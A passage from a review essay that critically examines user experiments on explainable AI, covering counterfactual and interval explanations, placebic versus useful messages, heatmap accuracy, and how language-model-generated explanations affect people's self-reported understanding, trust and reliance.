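| Block 2: estimate the true price alone | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Block 2: predict the AI's output | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
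| Block 3: choose the AI or oneself, all facts visible | Not significant | Not significant | Chose the AI more often (p < 0.01) |
| Block 3: the same, three facts hidden | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

### Whether the ranges improved understanding of the model

Röber and colleagues conclude from the smaller errors in the first block that interval explanations improve "model understanding". But those errors measure how close people's estimates came to the true price. Suppose the AI predicts €400,000 for a house worth €410,000. Someone who copies that prediction is only €10,000 off, even if they don't understand how the AI arrived at it.

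The ranges may have helped by leading people to stay closer to the AI's predictions. In the third block, the interval group chose the AI more often when all the facts were visible, and participants in every group tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. In the second block, where people estimated true prices without seeing the AI's prediction, the interval group no longer had a significant advantage. Röber and colleagues analysed only how far estimates were from the true price, but researchers could check this explanation by calculating how far each group's estimates in the first block were from the AI's predictions.

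The simulation task measured objective understanding by asking participants to predict the price the AI would output. The researchers detected no difference between the groups on this task. They acknowledge that the explanations helped people interpret individual predictions but did not enable them to reproduce the AI's behaviour.

This null result has several possible causes. The control group saw the AI's predictions for 20 houses before the second block and another prediction after each answer, so it had plenty of examples to learn from, like the control group in the restaurant study. Knowing what would make one house €50,000 cheaper may also be of little use in predicting the price of a very different house. Participants also had to get through 70 houses in about 25 minutes, for £1.50 and a chance of the gift card, and the researchers mention the risk that people answered carelessly.

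The evidence that ranges are better than points is also weak in this experiment. Röber and colleagues write in the abstract that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types, but they later report that the explanation types did not differ significantly. In the first block, errors were 0.16 standard deviations smaller with ranges than without an explanation, 0.12 smaller with points and 0.10 smaller with feature importance. The difference between ranges and points was therefore only 0.04 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce.

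Even the advantage over the control group is fragile. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.02. Correcting for the three types of explanation compared with the control group, by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, would lower it to 0.017, which this result would narrowly miss.

Unexpectedly, men made larger errors than women and relied less on the AI. The researchers couldn't explain this with age, education or experience of AI. They suggest that explanations may work differently for men and women, but an overall difference between the sexes isn't evidence of that.

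Ranges helped a great deal in the loan experiment, where people could look up the answer in the explanation, but did not measurably help in the house-price experiment, where people had to predict the output for a new house on their own. These results do not conflict, because the experiments tested different things. Both teams tested ranges generated by methods that some of their members had developed, so a replication by other researchers would be especially useful.

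### Earlier findings on point counterfactuals

Röber and colleagues had expected point counterfactuals to beat no explanation too, but the earlier evidence they list is mixed. Point counterfactuals improved people's performance on objective tasks in five studies, but three studies did not confirm this benefit, and one study is in both groups. Ratings were more favourable, and people in three studies found the explanations useful or satisfying. The tasks ranged from games to finding weaknesses in computer code, so the studies may disagree partly because they measured different skills.

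In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 people used an invented app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. They made predictions for 40 people, seeing the app's answer after each one, and then for another 40 without feedback. During the first half, the control group read only the result, such as "John is over the limit". A second group read a cause, namely that John had drunk four units of alcohol. A third group read a point counterfactual: with three units instead of four, John would have been under the limit.

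The counterfactual group predicted 63.6 per cent of the app's answers correctly, compared with 61.4 per cent for the group that read causes and 59.0 per cent for the control group. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.003) but not significantly better than the group that read causes, so the study offers both a positive and a null result. The gain over the control group was small, at fewer than four extra correct predictions out of 80. Satisfaction and trust were not significantly higher than in the control group.

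Unlike the house-price experiment, this study found a gain on simulation questions, even though its groups were smaller. However, its task was simpler. The app had five inputs and two possible answers, and each question in the second half told participants which input to consider. Learning from the same number of examples is much harder with ten inputs and a price to predict.

Warren and colleagues also found that, with or without explanations, practice improved predictions based on a person's sex or whether they had eaten, but not those based on weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. An example such as "80 kg instead of 75 kg" shows that the limit for one person lies between those two weights, but not the range of weights over which the new decision holds. A range would give more of that information, so ranges might help most with numerical inputs, but the study didn't include them.

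*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), one of the studies that found no objective gain, used a simulated app for people with diabetes. According to Warren and colleagues, some participants saw contrastive rules, which, like counterfactuals, compare the app's advice with an alternative. These participants reported better understanding than the control group and were better at identifying the decisive factor, but they didn't predict the app's advice more accurately. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

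*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) found much larger effects with a game. Players chose combinations of leaves from five plants to feed a group of aliens, and a model determined whether the number of aliens grew or shrank. After every second round, all players saw a summary of their choices, and those outside the control group also saw which choices would have worked better.

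In the first experiment, with 39 people, the outcome depended on three of the plants. By the end of twelve rounds, nobody in the control group had more than two aliens, the lowest possible number, while many people who saw counterfactuals were doing well. In the second experiment, with 43 people, the outcome depended on only two plants. Some of the control group made progress, but the counterfactual group still did better.

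Players can succeed in this game by copying the better choice shown in the explanation, so a large group of aliens doesn't necessarily mean that they understand the system. The researchers also asked players which plants mattered. The counterfactual group gave better answers in the harder version (p = 0.001), but not significantly better ones in the easier version (p = 0.55). Explanations may help most when people can't work out the system from examples alone. The measure may also have been too coarse to detect an effect. In the easier version, everyone who had seen counterfactuals recognised the most important plant, compared with 57 per cent of the control group, but the combined score did not reflect this difference.

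Point counterfactuals may also help people make decisions even if people don't find them clear. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people approved or rejected loans. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals made more correct decisions than those without AI help, but the difference was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.0149). This comparison also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's prediction. Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than a bar chart of feature importance. Each counterfactual explanation consisted of three alternative applications, so people had to compare several sets of values to see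 what mattered.

The direction of the change may also matter. In the AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), Ulrike Kuhl describes a follow-up to the alien game that compared explanations of what would have been better with explanations of what would have been worse. Players shown what would have been better outperformed all the other groups at some point in the game, and they identified the relevant plants better than players shown what would have been worse. All the counterfactuals in the house-price experiment described a cheaper house. A person estimating a price has no reason to want it higher or lower, so Kuhl's finding may not apply there, but showing changes in both directions would tell people more about how the AI values a house.

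## Experiments that varied what the explanation says

The explanations in the house-price experiment were accurate, but the people who saw them did not predict the AI's prices measurably better than the control group. Other null results may have occurred simply because the explanation was wrong or contained nothing useful. Researchers can test this by changing an explanation's content while keeping its form the same.

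### Useful messages and empty ones

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with placebic (empty) ones. The decision was when to file for Social Security, the public pension, a choice most Americans eventually face. People can start drawing it at any age from 62 to 70. Those who wait get larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so someone who will live a long time should usually wait. Couples have more to consider, because a spouse with a much smaller pension may get an extra benefit that stops growing at 67.

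The researchers recruited 189 adults in the United States through Prolific and divided them into three groups of 63. In a practice round, participants had seven and a half minutes for ten invented cases. Each case was a table listing a person's or couple's ages, lifespans and basic pension amounts. Participants used a slider to choose the age at which each person should file. They then saw the best age according to an online pension calculator and how many years off they were.

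The control group got only this feedback. The other groups also got a message that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an "AI agent". For a single person who should file at 70, the placebic message was that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. Participants had just seen that 70 was the best age, so they learned nothing new from it. The useful message, which the researchers call actionable, was that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments. Participants could apply that reason to the next case.

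In the test, participants chose 18 ages across ten more cases and saw no messages. They earned a bonus for each choice and lost a quarter of it for every year their choice differed from the calculator's answer. The test therefore works like a set of simulation questions, although participants could also do well by knowing about pensions.

| Average error in years | Control | Placebic | Actionable |
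|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The p-values below allow for the fact that the researchers compared three pairs of groups:

| Comparison on the test | Error | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable against placebic | p = 0.003 | p = 0.008 |
| Actionable against control | p = 0.073 | p = 0.036 |
| Placebic against control | p = 0.47 | p = 0.85 |

The actionable group clearly did better than the placebic group. Its lead over the control group is less certain. According to the article's abstract, the actionable group significantly outperformed both other groups, but this is true only of the bonus. Its average error was not significantly different from the control group's.

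The two measures come from the same 18 choices and differ mainly in how they treat large mistakes, so they don't really conflict. An error of four years already reduced the bonus to zero, so an error of eight years reduced it no further. The null result for average error was also close to significant. A rough calculation suggests that the p-value would have been about 0.03 without the correction for multiple comparisons. The actionable group was 0.35 years closer to the best age than the control group, or about 0.4 standard deviations, and a study with 63 people per group will often fail to detect a difference of that size.

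Shymanski and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which showed that the average errors of the placebic and control groups differed by less than half a year (p = 0.036). That margin is generous, though, because it is larger than the actionable group's lead over the control group.

### Why a survey would have missed the difference

After the test, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. All three groups rated the practice round, such as whether it had prepared them well. The two groups that received messages also rated how satisfied they were with the agent and whether its explanations had helped them understand the cases.

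None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. Satisfaction with the agent was almost identical for useful and empty messages (p = 0.84), and an equivalence test with a margin of half a point supported the conclusion that any difference was small (p = 0.048). But people who got useful messages made smaller errors afterwards, which a designer who measured only satisfaction would have missed.

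Ratings of whether the explanations had helped were somewhat higher for the useful messages (p = 0.09), but the researchers could show neither a difference nor equivalence. A larger survey might have detected a difference on this question, which is closer to self-reported understanding than the satisfaction questions are.

People who did better on the test also rated the practice round higher (satisfaction and accuracy correlated at 0.39). Participants saw their errors and bonuses after each test answer, so many probably rated the practice by how well they had just done on the test.

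The empty messages did not make people more satisfied with the practice round than no messages did (p = 0.61), although the researchers had expected them to. Other studies suggest that empty explanations can improve ratings. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty ("placebic") explanations in a nutrition app raised trust and perceived understanding about as much as real ones.

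### The earlier chess experiment

The same team had already compared no explanation, placebic explanations and actionable ones in an experiment on chess puzzles (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*). The two papers came out in the same year and make the same argument, but they count as two results because the participants and tasks were different.

The chess players, recruited on Mechanical Turk, practised up to ten puzzles about forks and pins. A fork attacks two pieces at once, and a pin stops a piece from moving because a more valuable one stands behind it. When players made a wrong move, the software recommended the best one. The placebic group also read that this move was the most advantageous, while the actionable group read, for example, that the move forks the king and rook with the pawn. The players then attempted up to five test puzzles without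 help.

The actionable group again scored significantly higher on the test than the placebic group (p = 0.024) but not significantly higher than the control group. Ratings again did not differ significantly. The placebic group had done significantly better than the control group during practice (p = 0.024), but it had the lowest average score on the test. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty messages gave people confidence without teaching them anything. If the researchers had measured performance only while the messages were on screen, they might have concluded that empty explanations help.

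This experiment is weaker evidence than the one on pensions. The researchers discarded attempts that were unfinished, were very slow or had more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371 test attempts, by 70 people. The score also rewarded speed, so a quick guess could earn more than a careful solution. And learning to spot forks in chess is not quite the same as understanding the software that recommends the moves.

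In both experiments, the placebic group did slightly worse on the test than the control group. Those gaps could easily be due to chance, but they make useful explanations look better when compared with empty ones than with none. A placebic group can't replace a control group, because people who get no explanation may do better than those who read an empty one.

### Correct and incorrect heatmaps

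Shymanski and colleagues compared useful text with empty text. An explanation can also be specific but wrong. Users usually can't tell when it is, because most methods for explaining a complex model only approximate how it works. Baer and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by asking 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs.

The AI put a graph in Class A if one particular section contained a peak and in Class B if that section contained a valley. The rest of the graph went up and down at random, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so people would struggle to find the decisive section on their own. A heatmap highlighted that section, but even with a perfect heatmap, participants still had to realise that the section's shape determined the class.

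One group saw heatmaps that highlighted the decisive section of each graph. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered that section. Participants first classified 20 training graphs and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then classified 20 test graphs with heatmaps but without feedback. Guessing would give a test score of 50 per cent. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

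| Overlap with the decisive section | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap did significantly worse than the group with perfect heatmaps. The researchers also tested whether they could rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 graphs. They could rule it out between 70 and 55 per cent overlap, so that shift made little difference to scores that were already close to guessing. The result between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the drop of 6.6 points was not significant (p = 0.059) but the true loss could have been more than ten points.

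With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, while many others did little better than guessing. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heatmaps therefore seem to have lowered the average by reducing the number of people who worked out the system, rather than by making everyone slightly worse.

People learned little even when most of the highlighted area was in the right place, possibly because a shifted highlight can cut off part of a peak, so that the rest looks like a rising or falling line. Many participants named the wrong pattern, and some of their answers were trends.

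Predicting the AI's answers and describing its rule were partly separate skills. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 described the right pattern. The others may have learned to recognise the shapes but been unable to describe them. Across all groups, another 23 people mentioned only the highlighting and no feature of the graph, so some of them may not have understood what the heatmap was for.

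People shown poor heatmaps often didn't notice how little they had learned. Forty per cent of those whose heatmaps had 70 per cent overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent of those with 55 per cent overlap. Among people shown perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed.

Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment didn't measure how much even a perfect heatmap helps compared with no heatmap. The guessing rate of 50 per cent is a reasonable substitute for a control group because the decisive section was so hard to find, but people might have learned something from 20 rounds of feedback alone. It is also unclear whether the least accurate heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right section.

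Baer and colleagues invented both the graphs and the AI, so they could set exactly how accurate their heatmaps were. With a real model, researchers often don't know how accurate an explanation is. If a heatmap then fails to improve people's test scores, it's hard to tell whether they misunderstood it or it highlighted the wrong thing.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Accurate explanations can also mislead people, because each one covers only part of how a system works. A chart might show Ana that income counts most in the lender's decisions, and she might wrongly think it also shows how much more she needs to earn.

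Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what is missing. They recruited 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them software that predicts the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient:

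- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall
- a coloured map of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary
- a counterfactual sentence giving the values that would have led to a low-risk prediction
- the complete model, as a formula or a tree diagram

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the correct answer for the other was "impossible to infer". For example, the bar chart showed that BMI was important but not whether a higher BMI would raise or lower the predicted risk.

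| Explanation | Right about information it contained | Recognised that information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% | 39% |
| Complete model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from a rough calculation using the published regression results. With three possible responses, guessing would be right a third of the time. For three of the explanations, people recognised missing information less often than that.

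Participants found the map and the bar chart easiest to understand, and they also read the most into them. Those who misread the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised that the information was missing. However, the statements differed between explanations, so the ranking of the explanations is less reliable than the overall finding that people overlook missing information.

The test may exaggerate the problem. People taking a quiz tend to assume that each question has an answer, and the participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. Some statements also matched common knowledge, so someone who agrees that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk of diabetes may be relying on what they know about diabetes rather than misreading the chart.

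People can also draw unjustified conclusions about the world from an explanation of a model. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that its software would have approved her if she had owned her home. She might conclude that owning a home makes people better at repaying loans, when the lender's data show only that homeowners tend to repay more reliably. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments with 364 people in total. Counterfactual explanations made participants more likely to see the inputs of an AI system as real causes. A note that such systems find correlations, which aren't necessarily causal, weakened the effect.

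Mistakes like these could contribute to null results, because someone who learns one fact from an explanation and wrongly infers another may gain on some test questions and lose on others. Xuan and colleagues did not test this. They gave every group explanations and asked about the content of each explanation, not about what the model would do in new cases.

### A chatbot that points out the limits

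Part of the same team looked for a remedy in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). They first interviewed nine people about software that scores applications for a higher credit card limit, showing them three explanations of one applicant's score. When the interviewees couldn't find the answer to a question in an explanation, they usually made an assumption and answered anyway. For example, one explanation consisted of curves that showed how the score would change as each input varied. One person assumed that the input with the steepest curve had affected the current score most, but the curves didn't show this.

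Giving people more explanations often didn't help. When the researchers showed all three explanations together, some interviewees took the other two as confirmation of what they already believed. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many of the mistakes uncorrected, because nobody had told the interviewees why their first interpretation was wrong.

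The researchers therefore built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question that the explanation on the screen can't answer, the chatbot says why and then shows one that can. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, while separate software calculates the explanations.

They tested it online with 316 people. About half saw bar charts of how much each input had counted towards an applicant's score, and the rest saw the curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to get the explanation alone, a limited chatbot that only pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, or the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

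The chatbot was no longer available during the test. Participants saw explanations for two new applicants and were asked ten questions. They could answer only four from the explanations, and for the other six, the right response was that they couldn't tell.

| Correct responses | Explanation alone | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, answerable questions | 68% | 79% | 80% |
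| Bar chart, unanswerable questions | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16% | 34% | 61% |

Each step up in guidance significantly improved performance on unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, adding the full Navigator to the curves raised scores by about 13 points, but the full Navigator had no significant advantage over the limited chatbot with either type of explanation.

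Scores on the answerable questions went up. They would have gone down if participants, after hearing several times from the chatbots that an explanation can't answer a question, had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" whenever in doubt.

Practice may explain part of the gain. People in the chatbot conditions spent more than six minutes on average asking questions, and took about 16 minutes for the whole study, compared with 10 for those who saw only the explanation. Time is less likely to explain the Navigator's advantage over the limited chatbot, since people used both for about as long.

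People's ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand hardly differed between the conditions, despite the improvement in understanding. With the bar charts, people who learned only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people who had no chatbot did, although they understood it better. A designer who relied on that rating might have removed a feature that improved understanding.

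Xuan and colleagues gave every group an explanation, and their questions tested whether people could read it correctly. Their results are good evidence that guidance makes people read explanations more carefully. Researchers have yet to test whether more careful readers are also better at predicting what a system will do once the explanation is removed.

### How much good content adds

Better content raises test scores, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. People scored 0.87 standard deviations higher with perfect heatmaps than with the least accurate ones. On the pension test, scores were about 0.6 standard deviations higher with useful messages than with empty ones, but only about 0.4 higher than with no messages, a difference of borderline significance. The restaurant study and others like it compare explanations with none, so the differences between good and bad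 explanations are a poor basis for predicting the gains in those studies.

Many people also do poorly when the explanation's content is good. More than half of those with perfect heatmaps got fewer than 16 of the 20 graphs right, and people who had read useful advice about pensions were two and a half years off on average. In the restaurant study, even the clearest sentences did not help measurably more than the vague one. Weak content can therefore be only one of several causes of the null results.

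## Explanations written by language models

The Explanation Navigator used a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) only to interpret questions and phrase replies. In most of the other experiments, researchers wrote the explanations themselves or generated them with fixed methods and templates. A language model can write a fluent explanation of almost any chart or decision within seconds, so designers can now add explanations that nobody had time to write before. But fluent text may make people feel better informed, or more willing to follow a system, without teaching them how the system works.

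### Charts with and without generated text

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether generated text helps people with the charts that explanation methods produce. Their preregistered experiment used seven scenarios, with charts from five methods. One chart ranked the inputs that mattered most to a credit-risk model, another showed how predicted demand for rental bikes varied with the weather, and a third coloured the part of a circuit board that a model had classified as faulty.

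The researchers gave each chart to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that processes images and text, along with a description of the task, the data and the model's published performance. They prompted it to write six parts: what the AI is for, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and what it means in practice. They picked GPT-5.6 Sol because it made the fewest errors of the six models they tried. Participants saw its text unedited.

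The text for the circuit board was about 200 words long. Participants read that the software scores each board out of 100 and rejects those below 90. They also read that the yellow areas of the heatmap had strongly influenced the score and the blue ones hardly at all, so an inspector should look for a missing or misaligned part near the yellow patch on the left. The text also compared the heatmap to a pointer and gave figures from an earlier study in which heatmaps had made inspectors more accurate.

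Each of the 128 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw all seven charts twice, once with the text and once without. Half saw the versions without text first. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction. The experiment measured what text adds to a chart, and it had no condition without an explanation because even a chart without text is an explanation.

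With the text, average self-reported understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01 (both p < 0.001). Self-reported understanding rose for every chart, by 0.19 to 0.53 points. An earlier run with 63 people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, produced similar gains of 0.43 in understanding and 0.30 in trust.

About 56 per cent of participants rated their understanding higher with the text, 19 per cent rated it the same and 26 per cent rated it lower. The median gain was only 0.14 points, equivalent to rating one of seven charts one point higher.

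### Ratings without a test

The experiment did not test objective understanding. Participants did not have to predict what a model would do, spot a wrong output or even read a value off a chart. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an "illusion" of understanding and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes systems.

The text for the circuit board produced the largest gain in self-reported understanding, although it included a warning that the heatmap shows where the model found an anomaly, not what caused it or what kind of defect it is. A reader who understood this would be better at interpreting the heatmap but would still know very little about how the model works, which is what the statement was about.

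Many participants can't have read the whole text. People typically need most of a minute to read 200 words, but half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on the page showing the circuit board with its explanation, including the time to enter their ratings. Across all seven charts, the median time per page was 22.7 seconds with text and 21.4 without, not a significant difference. Skimming may be enough to learn what the color yellow means. But the mere presence of an explanation may also have made people feel better informed. People in the pension experiment were likewise as satisfied with empty messages as with useful ones.

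In the chart experiment, participants who seldom used explainable-AI tools reported larger gains, whereas in the news experiment people with more AI competence gained more. This may be because everyone in the chart experiment was shown a technical graphic that experienced users could already read. People who start with low ratings also have more room to improve.

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports similar ratings for charts made with SHAP, a common method for calculating how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. Lay people rated the charts as easier to understand with generated text, and easier still when the text was tailored to the context. Tailoring made little difference to experts' ratings. These are also self-ratings, so they don't show whether the text improved people's actual understanding.

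### Seeing both versions

Participants who see the same chart with and without text can guess which version the researchers expect to do better. To check whether this affected the ratings, Truss and colleagues looked only at each person's first seven charts. At that point, half the participants had seen only charts without text and the other half only charts with text. Self-reported understanding was still 0.35 points higher with text (p = 0.004). Trust was about 0.1 points higher, which is not significant (p = 0.40).

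The table shows how the ratings depended on the order. The averages for the second round are calculated from the published effects.

| Average rating (1–5) | Seen in the first round | Seen in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, chart alone | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understanding, chart with text | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| Trust, chart alone | 3.83 | 3.70 |
| Trust, chart with text | 3.92 | 4.12 |

Self-reported understanding was about 0.1 points higher in the second round for both versions, perhaps because people had got used to the charts. The text seemed to add 0.46 points for people who saw the bare charts first but only 0.25 for those who saw the explained charts first. The researchers interpret this difference as learning. People may get more out of a text after struggling with the chart alone, but a general rise in the second round would produce the same numbers.

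Trust followed a different pattern. People trusted predictions with bare charts less if they had already seen the explained ones, and predictions with explained charts more if they had already seen the bare ones. This could be because people compared the two versions. It could also be a chance difference between the two halves of the sample, because the people who started with bare charts gave higher trust ratings overall. The first-round comparison is too imprecise to rule out the full gain of 0.26 points. The gain in trust may therefore be real, but the evidence for it depends on people having seen both versions.

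The gain in self-reported understanding doesn't have this weakness, but it may partly reflect politeness or expectation. Someone who has just seen a long, confident explanation may be reluctant to admit they don't understand.

### Whether feeling informed led to trust

Like the film researchers, Truss and colleagues ran a mediation analysis. They attributed 0.24 points of the rise in trust to the rise in self-reported understanding (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and almost none to anything else. This fits the idea that people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the model.

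As with the recommenders, though, a good fit doesn't establish which rating influenced the other. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the reverse analysis would work fairly well, attributing about 0.22 of the 0.35-point rise in self-reported understanding to the rise in trust. The researchers note that their analysis does not establish a causal mechanism.

### Plain text, persuasion and propaganda

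People may follow a system more readily after reading a fluent explanation, whether or not they understand it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 decisions each with help from GPT-4o. Half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year, and half whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, and a table of facts about the person.

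Each of the two tasks had four groups of 40 people. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also read an explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had prompted to write plainly for one group, persuasively for another, and in a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies" for the third.

In one case, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week earned more than the income threshold. The plain explanation listed her job, degree and investment gains, and suggested that bonuses could make up for the short hours. The propaganda version described her as an embodiment of the American dream and her short week as a clever strategy. GPT-4o wrote both texts to justify the same prediction, so neither is reliable evidence of how it made that prediction.

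All the main outcomes concerned decisions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of explanation (F = 0.91, p = 0.44). With 80 people per type, the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also found no evidence that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

Reliance, meaning how often people followed the prediction, did differ (p = 0.03). The plain explanation had the clearest effect, increasing reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Marusich and colleagues had expected the most persuasive text to increase reliance most. The propaganda version had no significant effect, possibly because people found it unconvincing.

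In an exploratory analysis, people who read explanations followed both correct and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow predictions without helping them tell correct ones from wrong ones, which may be why the extra reliance did not make them more accurate.

The procedure may have strengthened this effect. The text appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it was complete, so they had a reason to read it. In everyday use, many people would probably not read several paragraphs about each decision.

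### Explaining a verdict or explaining doubt

If fluent text makes people agree with an AI too readily, explaining why the AI is unsure might help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence*, using software that checks factual claims. They recruited 208 participants through Prolific and showed each person eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

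One claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false, with 31 per cent certainty. About a third of the participants saw only the claim, the verdict and the certainty. Another third also read the explanation that the claim misrepresented a quotation and that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

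The remaining participants read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. It listed evidence that raised or lowered the model's certainty, such as a headline that contradicted the claim and a phrase in the same headline that matched the claim's wording. Some people found these explanations confusing, perhaps because one headline could count both for and against a verdict.

Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They had five minutes per claim and could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict.

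| Outcome | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Rated helpfulness (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Reliance did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.164), and the researchers found no sign that an explanation's effect depended on whether the verdict was right. People who read about the uncertainty relied least on wrong verdicts, as the researchers had hoped, but also least on right ones. Confidence and trust did not differ significantly either.

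People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict alone for judging the system's reliability. This rating is related to self-reported understanding but is not a measure of it. No question tested whether people understood how the software reached its verdicts.

The clearest change in behaviour was that people given explanations read fewer of the documents. An explanation that summarises the evidence saves effort, and in this experiment reading less did no measurable harm. It could do harm if the summary misrepresented its sources, because fewer readers would notice.

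The explanations may also have made so little difference to decisions because everyone could read what the model had read, much as everyone in the restaurant study could see the ratings. Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents made up for the missing explanation. People judging incomes or students had only a table of facts and no independent source to check GPT-4o's reasoning against. This might explain why text increased reliance in the GPT-4o experiment but not in this one, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

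### A warning from chest X-rays

Medical training does not seem to protect people from overly convincing text. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. They judged 20 images in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, text, or both. A model trained on radiologists' reports generated the text.

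When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Text made them more likely to accept bad advice, and adding a heatmap reduced this effect. Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, partly because people also accepted more good advice when they read text.

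Participants nevertheless liked text best. They thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although all the versions were equally accurate. As in the other two decision experiments, the researchers measured whether people decided correctly, not whether they could predict what the AI would do.

### The evidence on tested understanding

*Tell Me a Story!* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) provides the most favourable evidence on objective understanding. The study used GPT-4 to turn SHAP's numbers into short narratives about why a model made a prediction. According to Marusich and colleagues, people who read the narratives tended to show much better objective understanding of the model's reasoning than people who saw the raw SHAP output. The narratives did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the AI's.

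This is the opposite of the result for incomes and students, where text changed reliance. However, the narratives were compared with raw SHAP output, which many lay people struggle to read, so almost any competent translation could improve their answers. The comparison also doesn't show how much they would have understood with no explanation.

A narrative can also add things that are not in the numbers. Some data scientists surveyed by Martens and colleagues pointed out that the stories involve assumptions. For example, if SHAP shows that having few absences raised a student's predicted chance of passing, a language model may add that the student is disciplined. This is plausible, but the prediction model did not calculate it. Generated text also depends on the explanation it describes. If a heatmap highlights the wrong section of a graph, a language model may describe that section fluently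 and make the mistake more convincing.

There is good evidence that generated text makes people feel they understand more, at least when it accompanies a technical chart. The text can also make people follow a system more often, including when the system is wrong, but this did not happen when they could easily check the evidence. It is much less certain that the text improves understanding as measured by tests, because the favourable result comes from a comparison with numbers that few lay people can read. Researchers could resolve more of this by adding simulation questions to an experiment like the one with the seven charts, and asking them after the text is off the screen.

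## Where the experiments agree, and why many find no effect

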